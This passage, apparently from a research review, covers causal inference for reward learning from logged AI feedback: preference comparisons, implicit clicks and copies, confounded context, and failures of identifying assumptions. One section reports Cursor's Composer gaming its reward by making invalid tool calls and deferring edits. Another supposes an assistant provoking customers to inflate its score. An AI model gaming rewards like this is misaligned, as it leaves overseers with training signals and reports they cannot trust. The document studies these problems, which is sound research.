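Watching the same person in different conditions can help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that, under a choice model like the one above, behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. The analyst can also assume that the reward for one action in each state is known, but a wrong assumption gives wrong rewards without making the model fit any worse. Comparisons between responses also leave the reward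 partly undetermined. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analyse what remains undetermined for both demonstrations and comparisons in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022).

The ambiguity is harmless if every remaining reward leads to the same action, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. For the supervisor's late decision, any cost between 0.05 and 0.30 gives the same rule of stepping in only after an escalation.

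### Combining actions and outcomes

Robot researchers already use both kinds of evidence. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one method, Sirius, that treats takeovers as corrections and as evidence of how much people trust the robot. Another, RLIF, gives a negative reward when a takeover begins, so it doesn't have to assume that the person's corrections are good. *Q-OIL* trains two value estimates. One learns only from task outcomes, while the other adds a bonus for the person's corrections and guides what the robot tries next. Keeping them separate stops the bonus from also rewarding the mistakes that led to the takeover. Q-OIL achieved 10–50% higher success than competing methods.

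In the complaints example, outcomes show how much each intervention helps, after adjustment for escalation, but not what the supervisor's time is worth. Once the learner knows the effects, her actions provide evidence of that value. The learner needs both to judge whether early help is worthwhile if she will step in later on escalated complaints. It is worthwhile only if her time per intervention is worth less than 0.20. The range of 0.05 to 0.30 leaves the question open, while the choice model's estimate of 0.175 favours early help by only 0.015.

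That estimate also reflects the supervisor's own priorities. If she avoids difficult customers because she is tired, or steps in too often because her manager counts interventions, a system that learns from her choices will adopt her priorities instead of the company's or the customers'.

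## What happens when reward models for language models are trained on observed feedback?

Developers of language models learn from far more choices than one supervisor makes. Paid annotators compare pairs of responses, and users click on, copy, edit and rate what an assistant writes. Annotators judge what a developer gives them, whereas users decide what to ask, which answers to read and whether to react. Those decisions affect the recorded reactions, so a reward model trained on these reactions can score an answer higher or lower for reasons other than its quality.

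### Comparisons, ratings, copies and edits

To fit a Bradley–Terry reward model, developers look for the scores that minimise

−Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response to prompt x that a person chose, y_l is the one they rejected, and the sum runs over all comparisons.

A model trained on ratings or copies scores one response at a time, for example by setting the probability of a copy to σ(r(x, y)). In a comparison, a person who is generous about everything raises both scores by the same amount, so the generosity cancels out. It doesn't cancel in ratings, so a response looks better if generous people happened to read it. A taste for one kind of response, such as the experts' taste for jargon, doesn't cancel in either case.

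Copies and clicks also don't clearly show which answers users rejected. In a comparison, one answer always loses, but a user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have liked it and simply moved on.

Edits are harder to classify because they are both a kind of comparison and an intervention. A reviewer who rewrites an answer presumably thinks the new version is better, but the rewrite also affects any later rating. An answer without edits may be good, or the reviewer may never have opened it.

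| Feedback | Treatment | Propensity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The prompt and the two responses | The chance that this person would see this prompt and pair | Which response the person picks |
| Rating | The response | The chance that this person would read it | The rating |
| Click or copy | The user's decision to react | The chance that the user would react to this response | Whether the user liked the response |
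| Edit | The reviewer's change | The chance that the reviewer would change this response | How the answer fares afterwards |

In research on feedback such as clicks and copies, "propensity" usually means the probability that a user gives feedback, not the probability of receiving help. Weighting by this propensity can correct for users who stay silent, but not for a supervisor who changed the result.

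### What comparisons can identify

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, whose causal account of preference learning supplied the comparison row of the table, also worked out what such data can reveal. For every prompt x and pair of responses y and y′, each person has a potential choice, and the log records it only for pairs that the person saw. Under consistency, exchangeability and positivity, the average potential choice equals p, the share of people in the log who chose y over y′ for that prompt. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

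r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = log(p/(1 − p)).

The data therefore identify only the difference between the two scores.

In practice, the same prompt and pair of responses rarely occurs twice, so a reward model has to predict choices between texts that nobody has compared. It can do this if people's choices depend on a limited number of features, such as how accurate or polite a response is. Positivity then has to hold for combinations of features instead of exact texts. This requirement is weaker, but real data can still violate it.

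In one experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar made some combinations of two response qualities rarer by increasing the correlation between the qualities in the training data. The reward model's accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8% on test data where the qualities were related differently. For example, if accurate responses are nearly always polite too, a reward model can't distinguish a preference for accuracy from a preference for politeness. It can predict new choices from the same source well and still fail on a response that is accurate but rude.

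Their other experiment added confounding. Users had different aims, and a user's aim influenced both the type of prompt they wrote and the response they preferred. The researchers compared three reward models:

- An ordinary model learned one score for everyone.
- A multihead model used a shared summary of the text, with a separate score for each aim.
- An adversarial model was also trained to keep information about the user's aim out of the shared summary.

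When each aim occurred with more than one type of prompt, the multihead and adversarial models were more accurate than the ordinary model on new combinations of aim and prompt type. They could learn what a good answer looks like from one group of users and apply it to prompts that this group rarely wrote. When each aim occurred with only its own type of prompt, the accuracy of all three models fell below 55%, barely better than guessing. No training example showed how users with one aim would judge answers to the other type of prompt, so a better design could not make up for the missing data.

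HH-RLHF, a widely used set of response comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic, has this kind of gap. Some contributors asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful response. Others tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful response, and the data set records the other response as preferred. The data don't show how someone looking for help would have judged the responses to a provocation.

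Asking people why they chose a response is one way to separate correlated qualities. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on choices and stated reasons. When the test data differed from the training data, its method had up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of competing methods.

### Why randomly assigned readers matter

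Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) stated the problem earlier in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*. They consider data in which each text has a single numerical response, such as an Amazon rating or the number of upvotes on Reddit. In their main example, people who use hate speech are more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them highly, so a model trained on the ratings may fail to unlearn hate speech.

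Suppose one person in ten enjoys hateful posts and rates them 1, while everyone else rates them 0. If everyone read such a post, its average rating would be 0.1. On a website where people who enjoy these posts are nine times as likely as others to open one, they make up half of its readers, and its average rating is 0.5.

Lin and colleagues define the value of a language model f as

V(f) = E[g(X)], with X drawn from f,

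where g(x) is the average rating if everyone in the population read text x. Training on the website's ratings would replace g(x) with the average among people who chose to read x. To avoid this, the researchers use crowdsourced data in which a platform assigns texts to annotators at random. An annotator's tastes then can't influence what they read.

The crowdsourced texts don't come from the model that the developer wants to improve, so Lin and colleagues weight them. Their method, causal preference optimisation, looks for the model with the highest value of

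(1/n) Σ [P_f(X_i)/P_R(X_i)] × Y_i,

where P_f(X_i) is the probability that the model writes text X_i, P_R(X_i) is the probability that the platform assigned it, and Y_i is the rating. This is inverse probability weighting with a text as the treatment. The estimate is unbiased if the assignment probabilities are known and every text the model could write had some chance of being assigned.

That last condition is hard to meet. If a platform draws texts from a fixed collection, it never assigns texts outside that collection, yet a language model gives almost every text a small probability. Lin and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice, because developers often first train the model on similar texts. They also mention that it can help to treat the collection as a sample from a wider range of texts and estimate P_R with a language model, though the guarantee then depends on that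 estimate.

The doubly robust version adds an outcome model ĝ, which predicts ratings for any text:

(1/n) Σ [P_f(X_i)/P_R(X_i)] × (Y_i − ĝ(X_i)) + the average of ĝ over texts from f.

The developer can train ĝ on confounded data, because the random readers' ratings correct its errors. In the hate speech example, an outcome model trained on the website's ratings would predict 0.5. Random readers would rate the posts 0.4 lower on average, so the corrected estimate would be 0.1. The second term uses unrated texts, which take almost no compute to generate. This term makes the estimate more precise if there are many more unrated texts than rated ones and ĝ predicts better than a constant would.

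Lin and colleagues tested both versions with and without confounding, and report that they improved language models more than the baselines did. The doubly robust version remained effective under difficult confounding. This agrees with the theory, but it isn't evidence that confounded ratings are enough by themselves, because the guarantee against a wrong ĝ comes from the randomised part of the data.

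Jin and Syrgkanis prove a similar result for logs in which users choose their own language model. They combine three sources: the log, a smaller experiment that provides unbiased outcomes, and simulations of what other models would have written. The experiment and the simulations are enough to identify how good each model is for a given context. The log makes the estimate more precise but can't replace either of the other two sources.

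Developers have strong reasons to skip the experiment. Loghmani (2025) points out in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* that companies use language models to write content that directly affects measures such as conversion rate, the share of visitors who buy something. A company that already records those results can train on them at little extra cost.

### Who gives feedback

Even if everyone read the same texts, only some would react to them. Suppose customers in the complaints example can rate the service afterwards. Those whose complaint was resolved leave a good rating 10% of the time, and the others leave a bad one 40% of the time. The company receives about 152 good ratings and 190 bad ones, so only 44% of the ratings are good, although the company resolved 76.2% of complaints.

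Weighting fixes this if the company knows the two response rates. Each good rating counts ten times and each bad one 2.5 times, which restores 1,524 resolved complaints and 476 unresolved ones. The company can estimate the rates because its log records every resolution. If it had only the ratings, the same numbers would also fit a company that resolves 44% of complaints and hears from 17% of customers regardless of outcome. The company couldn't tell which explanation was right, because the chance that a customer leaves a rating depends on whether the complaint was resolved, and silent customers don't report that.

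In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) apply weights of this kind to clicks, copies and upvotes. They argue that users are more likely to react to responses they feel strongly about, so a reward model trained only on reactions learns from an unrepresentative sample. CausalRM estimates the probability that a user gives feedback on a response and weights the feedback by the inverse of that probability.

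CausalRM also corrects for errors in the feedback by modelling how they arise. A simple version of the idea works as follows. If 20% of satisfied users accidentally register as dissatisfied, and 10% of dissatisfied users register as satisfied, the recorded share of satisfied users is

0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.7p,

where p is the true share. A recorded 52% then implies a true share of 60%. CausalRM builds such a correction into the training loss, so that it is equivalent to the loss with error-free feedback. The correction works only if the error rates are right. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* also corrects training losses for errors in preference data, but concentrates on noise instead of who responds.

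With CausalRM's rewards, language models improved by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests of how they handle harmful requests. The reward models were tested on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. These datasets contain deliberately annotated responses, not records of user clicks, so the results don't show how well the method estimates response rates in a working product.

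Several of the same researchers deal with missing rejections in Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a user copies a response only if they like it and are also inclined to act. Let p be the estimated probability that the user likes a response and t the estimated probability that the user acts. The probability of a copy is then p × t, and the probability that a user liked a response without copying it is

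P(liked | no copy) = p(1 − t)/(1 − pt).

With p = 0.6 and t = 0.5, the probability that an uncopied response was liked is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Training therefore counts the response as 43% liked and 57% disliked, rather than as a rejection. The method then updates both estimates and repeats the calculation.

Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if these probabilities are correct. But the log records only how often users copy a response, which is the share of users who like it multiplied by the share of those users who copy it. A copy rate of 24% could mean that 80% like the response and 30% of those copy it, or that 30% like it and 80% of those copy it. Both pairs of estimates are stable under the training procedure, because each produces labels that agree with it on average. More data of the same kind therefore can't correct a wrong pair. Separating the two quantities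 requires other information, such as knowing of a kind of response that satisfied users always copy.

The experiments used the same three collections as CausalRM, with simulated copying of responses. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each model's predictions explain. The naive model treats every uncopied response as a rejection.

| Data | Naive model | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
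|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The ranking depends partly on the measure, since some competing methods had a lower mean absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The advantage over the naive model was largest when copies were rare. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of the responses they liked, and about 0.10 when they copied 90%.

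Wang and colleagues then used the reward models to train language models. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with ImplicitRM scored 0.926 for safety on HarmBench, compared with 0.838 for the naive method and 0.906 for the best alternative. Another language model judged which responses were safe.

The simulation leaves out the problem that motivated the method. Wang and colleagues observe that satisfied users often copy answers to factual questions but rarely copy replies in casual conversation. In their simulation, however, simulated users were equally likely to copy any response they liked, whatever it was about, and never copied one they disliked. The results show that ImplicitRM can handle missing copies, but not that it can distinguish a bad response from a good one of a kind that people seldom copy.

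The simulated users also differ from those in the proof. The proof assumes that, among users shown the same text, liking a response is unrelated to acting on it. The simulation meets this assumption only if the text alone determines whether the user likes the response. Real users can disagree about the same text, and those who like it most may also be the most likely to act. ImplicitRM also treats every copy as approval, although people can click by mistake or copy an answer to complain about it.

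### Adjusting comparisons for their context

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, work with confounding that was already in the data. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses

β × log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))

as the score of a response, where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before training, and β controls how far the two can move apart. A response therefore scores highly if training has made it more likely.

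The confounder u is the context in which people made a comparison. In HH-RLHF, u is the annotators' task, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The other data set, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), contains about 385,000 comparisons inferred from votes on Reddit. In SHP, u is the community the comparison came from. There are 18 communities, which differ in the questions people ask, the answers they write and the answers they like.

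Le and colleagues want to know how often people would prefer one response if the context had no influence on which texts they saw. The standard adjustment averages over contexts:

Σ_u P(prefer y to y′ | x, y, y′, u) × P(u).

Suppose people prefer y in 90% of comparisons in one context and 20% in another, and 80% of the comparisons come from the first context. The raw preference is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%. If both contexts should count equally, the adjusted preference is 55%.

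To calculate that 55%, the learner needs separate preferences from each context. The published algorithm instead adds the name of each sampled context to the prompt and trains on the same recorded choice every time, so a preference recorded for harmlessness also becomes a training example for helpfulness. Because the added name is unrelated to the choice, a sufficiently flexible model would learn the raw 76% in both contexts. Averaging the two would still give 76%, so the algorithm as written doesn't carry out the adjustment in the formula.

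The data would make a correct adjustment hard anyway. A Reddit thread belongs to one community, so its votes don't show how another community would have judged the same answers. HH-RLHF has the gap between helpfulness and harmlessness that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar identified. A learner could fill these gaps only by assuming that preferences carry over between similar texts.

The method nevertheless did better than ordinary DPO at predicting held-out choices:

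| Language model | SHP, DPO | SHP, causal DPO | HH-RLHF, DPO | HH-RLHF, causal DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 58.6% | 64.5% | 57.4% | 58.2% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 60.5% | 63.7% | 58.2% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.6% | 64.5% | 60.2% | 62.9% |

All these figures are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each test used 256 comparisons. If so, the smallest gain was two comparisons and the largest was 15, and each figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

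Le and colleagues also had a larger language model compare new responses with those people had preferred in the data. Causal DPO had the highest win rate in five of six combinations of model and data set. In the sixth, the largest model on HH-RLHF, it had the lowest win rate, at 57.5%, compared with 58.2% for ordinary DPO and 59.9% for a variant that adjusts β during training.

Although the confounding in this study is real, accuracy on held-out choices doesn't measure whether the method removed it. The held-out choices come from the same contexts as the training data, so they contain the same confounding, and a model that removed it could score lower. A more informative test would break the link between context and prompt, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did.

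Le and colleagues left Lin and colleagues' methods out of the comparison because those need randomised data or an outcome model. They also describe the doubly robust version as sensitive to a wrong outcome model. When the assignment probabilities are known, a wrong outcome model can make the doubly robust estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

### Conversations with more than one intervention

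None of these methods estimates the effect of a sequence of interventions. Lin and colleagues link one text to one rating, CausalRM and ImplicitRM weight or classify individual responses, and the comparison methods consider one prompt with two responses. Jin and Syrgkanis model one choice of language model, one output and one outcome. A developer can put the earlier turns of a conversation into the prompt, but the analysis then takes those turns as given and leaves out the effect of an early reply on what the customer writes next.

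In the complaints example, a method that corrects only for silent customers would at best recover the 76.2% resolution rate, not the 54% that the assistant would achieve alone.

Adjusting for context doesn't work either. If the company treats escalation as context, it holds escalation fixed, and early help again seems useless. Le and colleagues explicitly exclude variables that the treatment has influenced. That is sound advice for a single decision, but here leaving out escalation would confound the estimated effect of late help.

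Comparisons also identify only differences in score between responses to the same prompt, so a developer could add five points to every response to an angry customer without changing any predicted choice. The bonus is harmless if the assistant answers a single prompt, because every answer gets it. But in a conversation, the assistant's early replies influence whether the customer becomes angry, so an assistant trained to maximise its total score could raise that score by provoking customers, even though the reward model fits every comparison perfectly.

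People could instead compare whole conversations that start from the same complaint. Their choices would then reflect whether the customer became angry and whether the problem was solved. But if a supervisor rescued one of the conversations, people would be judging the assistant and the supervisor together.

Lin and colleagues' weights could in principle extend to this case. The treatment would be the whole series of replies and interventions, and the weights would use one ratio per turn, as in importance sampling. For an assistant that writes new replies, the weights would have to include the probability of every reply, so they would soon become extreme.

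## Which identifying assumptions fail for AI training data?

G-computation, weighting and the methods for learning rules can give wrong answers if consistency, exchangeability or positivity fails. In AI logs, the assumption most at risk depends largely on who or what intervened. People often act on information that isn't recorded, which threatens exchangeability. Software's inputs can be logged, but it often follows a fixed rule, which threatens positivity. The table gives typical failures in four kinds of log.

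| Kind of log | Exchangeability | Positivity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations a person took over | The person heard the customer's tone of voice | Company policy requires a takeover whenever a customer mentions a lawyer | A takeover can be a short hint or a full refund |
| Code a user corrected before it ran | The user knew what the code was for | Users fix every piece of code that visibly won't run | A correction can be one character or a rewrite |
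| Agent actions that needed approval | The user knew which files mattered | A standing rule approves some actions every time | An approval can follow careful reading or none |
| Answers a filter replaced | Holds if the log keeps everything the filter read | The filter replaces every answer above its threshold | The replacement can be a refusal or a milder answer |

### Reasons that nobody recorded

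A programmer may correct an assistant's code because it will handle real payments, but leave the same code alone in a throwaway script. The code's purpose affects both whether the programmer corrects it and how much harm an error would do, but the log contains only the request, the code and the edit. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) analyses this kind of hidden confounding, in which the earlier decision-maker used information missing from the log.

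A variant of the complaints example shows how large the error can be. Suppose half of the escalated complaints come from furious customers and half from mildly annoyed ones. The supervisor can tell the two groups apart, but the log records only that each complaint was escalated.

| Escalated complaints | Resolved without late help | Resolved with late help | Supervisor steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
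| Furious customers | 0.10 | 0.50 | 95% |
| Mild customers | 0.50 | 0.70 | 65% |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.60 | 80% |

The averages are the same as before, so the assistant would still resolve 54% of complaints alone. But the supervisor leaves only 5% of furious customers without help, compared with 35% of mild ones. Seven out of eight unhelped escalated complaints therefore come from mild customers, and the log shows a resolution rate of

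(1 × 0.10 + 7 × 0.50) / 8 = 0.45

instead of 0.30. The g-formula then gives 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.63 for never stepping in. Inverse probability weighting and the doubly robust estimator give the same wrong answer, and a log of two million complaints would only make it more precise.

Late help also looks less useful than it is. In the log, 58% of escalated complaints that received late help were resolved, so the benefit appears to be 13 percentage points instead of 30. If late help cost 15% of what a resolved complaint is worth, the company would conclude that the supervisor should stop helping with escalated complaints, even though that help is worth twice its cost on average.

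The assistant looks better than it is because the supervisor concentrates on the hardest cases. If she instead helped 65% of furious customers and 95% of mild ones, the estimate would be 0.45, which is too low. The analyst can't tell from the log alone whether the estimate is too high or too low.

If the company recorded which customers were furious, the g-formula would give the correct answer again: 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.54. But the estimate would depend heavily on the 15 furious customers who received no help at either point, each with a weight of 40. The effective sample size for never stepping in would drop from 286 to 136. Recording more reasons makes exchangeability more plausible but leaves fewer comparable cases for each option.

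The new system doesn't need access to the recorded reason. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) studies policies that must act without a factor recorded in the historical data, and shows that reweighting with the full data can recover the policies' value. The company could therefore label old phone recordings by tone and use the labels to evaluate an assistant that reads only text.

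In preference data, the unrecorded factor is often the aim of the person giving feedback. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar supplied it in their experiments but acknowledge that developers usually can't observe it.

### Options that never appear in the log

If a filter replaces every answer whose risk score is above 0.9, the log contains no cases of users reading those answers. A developer who wants to raise the threshold can't learn from the log whether the filter prevented harm or blocked useful answers. Collecting more conversations under the same filter wouldn't help, because it would replace those answers too.

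Making a rule stricter can cause the same problem. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) studies software "gates" that check each action an AI agent proposes. In one example, a log records an agent taking four steps with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, all allowed by the current gate. A new gate with a threshold of 0.94 would intervene at the third step. If it ended the task there, the log would already show everything the agent had done up to that point. If it refused the action and let the agent try something else, the log would not show what the agent would do next, because it contains no refusals.

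Zhao and colleagues tested this with 7,200 logged tasks that an agent performed on a simulated computer. One of their retry gates would have refused at least one action in 41% of the tasks. Based on the log alone, harm could have occurred in anywhere from 10% to 45% of tasks under that gate.

Text creates another difficulty because hardly any conversation occurs twice. The review *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) cites a proof that strict overlap shrinks towards zero as the number of recorded features grows, and leaves open what this implies for text. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) describes an extreme case. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether polite answers get better ratings, and adjusts for the full text of each answer to rule out other differences. The full text determines whether an answer is polite, so the probability of politeness given the text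 is always 0 or 1. The analyst has to leave out some of the text, but leaving out too much brings back the confounding.

Sometimes overlap only appears to be missing. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) distinguishes a real lack of overlap from one that arises because the analyst adjusts for irrelevant words. Suppose the supervisor reacts only to escalation, and three customers with escalated complaints happen to mention a lamp. If all three get help, a model that predicts help from every word may estimate a propensity close to 1 for escalated complaints that mention a lamp, although the true propensity is 0.8. More data or a better choice of features corrects this error. Neither helps when the lack of overlap is real, for example because company policy sends every complaint that mentions a lawyer to the supervisor.

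Preference data often fall between these cases. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report a correlation of 0.63 between how truthful a response is and how well it follows instructions in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set. Truthful responses that ignore the instructions are uncommon but do occur, so a large enough data set could separate the two qualities.

### One label for different acts

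The complaints log records late help only as a yes or no. Suppose that late help on escalated complaints is a refund half the time and an apology the other half. Refunds resolve 80% of the complaints that get them, and apologies resolve 40%, so the average is 60%, as before. If the company stops giving refunds, the rate with late help falls to 40%, but nobody could predict this from the log. Recording what the supervisor did solves the problem, provided that the log also records why the supervisor chose a refund or an apology.

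"The supervisor stayed out" can be ambiguous too. In the log, it means the supervisor was available and chose not to act. If the company withdraws her, the assistant and the customers may behave differently because nobody is available. Zhao and colleagues found such an effect when they told an agent in its instructions about a gate. Of 400 tasks, 181 ended in an abort, more than they had predicted from logs of an agent that didn't know about the gate. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) warns that human participants may also use a chatbot differently from ordinary users if they know researchers are logging their conversations.

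When the intervention is a piece of text, a simple description of it can cover several changes. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) points out that changing one feature of a text can also change its topic and meaning. For example, a reviewer who makes an answer more concise may also remove a warning, so a better rating doesn't show that users prefer concise answers.

The notation for potential outcomes also assumes there is no "interference", which is when one case's treatment affects another's outcome. Hernán and Robins imagine that Zeus dies after his heart transplant because Hera's transplant upset him, though he would have survived if she hadn't had one. The effect of a transplant on Zeus then has no single value, because it depends on whether Hera has one. A supervisor's help can also cause interference, since time spent on one complaint isn't available for others.

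AI agents can affect each other through shared files. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, one agent worked for up to seven steps, and a second agent continued from the files the first had left. The second agent broke the safety rules in 11.5% of these tests, compared with 17.8% of tests that started with clean files.

Training can also link users who never interact. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, so a user's correction in the morning can influence the code someone else receives that afternoon.

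### Interventions missing from the log

A user can copy an assistant's code into another program and fix it there, or a supervisor can phone a customer without making a note. The log then records the case as one without human help.

In the original complaints example, which doesn't distinguish furious from mild customers, suppose that a quarter of the late help for escalated complaints happens in unrecorded phone calls. Among complaints without early help, the log lists 240 escalated complaints as unhelped. Nobody helped 120 of them, and 36 of those were resolved. The supervisor phoned the other 120 customers and resolved 72 of their complaints. The logged resolution rate without help is therefore 108/240 = 0.45, and the estimate for never stepping in is again 0.63. Hidden anger and hidden phone calls produce the same error but require different fixes, and the company can't tell from the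 estimate which fix it needs.

Approval logs have the opposite problem, because they can suggest a decision that nobody made. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its permission requests but rejected 39% of its plans. This difference suggests that many users approve individual actions out of habit. Almost half of the active command-line users had written rules that approve certain shell commands automatically, and 62% of users had at some point switched off the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands.

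An action in the log may therefore have run because someone read it carefully, clicked without reading, or wrote a rule months earlier. A reward model that treats all three as approval will overestimate how much users like the agent's actions. Even a recorded click is weak evidence of approval. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic showed each tester a clearly dangerous command in place of one ordinary request per session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

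### Outcomes missing from the log

A model can learn to exploit missing outcomes during training, as Cursor's Composer did. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded training examples in which a call was invalid. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples weren't penalized. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

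A model in training can change which of its outcomes go missing, so a correction that was right for last month's log may be wrong for the next one. In a medical study, by contrast, the analyst's scoring formula doesn't cause patients to drop out.

The record of an outcome can also lack a necessary detail. If a gate would have stopped a task at the third step, the analyst needs to know whether any harm happened before or after that. Using 300 tasks with the time of each harmful action, Zhao and colleagues could certify that a stopping gate would limit harm to at most 6.4% of tasks. Without the times, the lowest limit they could certify was 15.9%. Collecting more tasks doesn't resolve the uncertainty if their records lack the same detail.

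### Models and reviewers that change

A log collected over a year usually covers several versions of a model. If the supervisor stepped in more often with the worse versions, the version is a confounder. Developers can adjust for the version if they recorded it, but the adjustment doesn't tell them how the next version will behave. Zhao and colleagues found that the original model reproduced all 99 logged tasks when given the same inputs and random seeds, but a new model given the same inputs didn't reproduce any of them from start to finish.

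Reviewers also change, sometimes within an hour. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The Decoder reports that over longer periods, users give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. New users let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, replacing most requests for approval. Approval data from before and after that change therefore come from different kinds of reviewer.

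If the data recorded how many requests a user had already seen, how experienced the user was and whether a person or software made the decision, an analyst could adjust for these, but the data still wouldn't show how carefully a tired user had read the last request.

### Where AI logs are better than medical records

Software's choices can have exactly known propensities, unlike a doctor's. A language model assigns a probability to every reply it could write, so a developer who keeps the model version and settings knows the propensity of each logged reply. Zhao and colleagues add that the output can depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same time, so the log should also record how the model was running.

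This advantage applies only to the software's choices. In the complaints example, the company could know exactly how likely the assistant was to write each reply, but not how likely the supervisor was to step in. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) avoids this gap by letting software decide when to intervene. In one of the paper's experiments, an AI agent handled orders for simulated customers. Each time the agent proposed to use a tool, a coin toss decided whether a second model would review the proposal. The reviewer could approve the proposal, replace it or ask the customer for more information.

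As in a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, the coin toss ensures exchangeability and positivity at each decision, and it makes the propensities known. Consistency is easier to ensure than with human reviewers, because one model does all the reviewing. Sawarni and colleagues still have to assume that one case doesn't affect another.

They could then check their estimates in a way that no hospital can. They used 2,280 randomised cases to estimate how much each of nine review policies would improve the agent's success rate, then ran the agent 456 times under each policy. For eight of the nine, the directly measured improvement fell within the interval estimated from the randomised cases. The estimates for whole policies also relied on a model of how the benefit of review varies, and randomisation doesn't guarantee that this model is correct.

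### What more data and better logging can cure

Bareinboim and colleagues argue that more data, memory and computing power will not solve every decision problem. More data reduces random error, but several of the failures in AI logs would remain in an infinitely large log.

| Problem | Does more data of the same kind cure it? | Does better logging cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Some combinations are rare | Yes | No |
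| Irrelevant words distort the propensities | Yes | No, but choosing better features helps |
| People acted for unrecorded reasons | No | Yes, if someone can record the reasons |
| A rule always blocks or always escalates | No | No |
| One label covers several acts | No | Yes |
| Some interventions or outcomes are missing | No | Yes, if the company can observe them |
| Cases affect one another | No | Partly, if the log shows which cases are connected |
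| Models and reviewers change | No | Yes for past versions, but not for future ones |

Better logging usually helps only with future cases. A company can start logging each customer's mood tomorrow, but it can fill in last year's values only if it kept recordings or other evidence. Some reasons for intervening are also hard to record, because an experienced supervisor may sense that a conversation is going badly without being able to explain why.

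### When past interventions change preferences

When the outcome is a person's judgement, an intervention can change the standard that person applies, whereas a medical treatment doesn't change what counts as death. The intervention can change the person's preferences or how they express them.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) studied how people express preferences. The researchers taught participants the scoring rules of a simple delivery game, so they knew what participants were supposed to value. They then asked participants to compare short stretches of play, and tried to influence whether they judged the points earned in each stretch or the quality of the decisions. These can differ, just as buying a lottery ticket may have been a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

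| What the researchers changed | Shift towards judging points | Shift towards judging decisions |
|---|---|---|
| They displayed each stretch's score on the chosen standard | Yes | Yes |
| They trained people to use the standard | Yes | Yes |
| They trained people in one game and tested them in another | Yes | No |
| They changed only the wording of the question | Yes, but small | Not statistically significant |

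The first experiment had about 40 participants per group and the others only 9 or 10, so the smaller effects are uncertain. Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game that involved chance, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider both the points earned and the prospects at the end, but the only statistically significant shift was towards judging decisions.

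If developers train a reward model on the assumption that people judge results, it will misinterpret comparisons in which people judged decisions. Recording the question people were asked and the training they received prevents developers from mixing different standards without noticing. But these records don't show which standard a group used, and outside a game nobody knows the true scoring rules.

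AI systems can also influence the people who evaluate them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label texts on subjective questions, some of them with suggestions from a language model. People often adopted the suggestions, which changed the overall distribution of labels. When the researchers used these labels to test language models, the models appeared significantly more accurate. In a log that contains only the final labels, the agreement between people and the model would look like independent confirmation.

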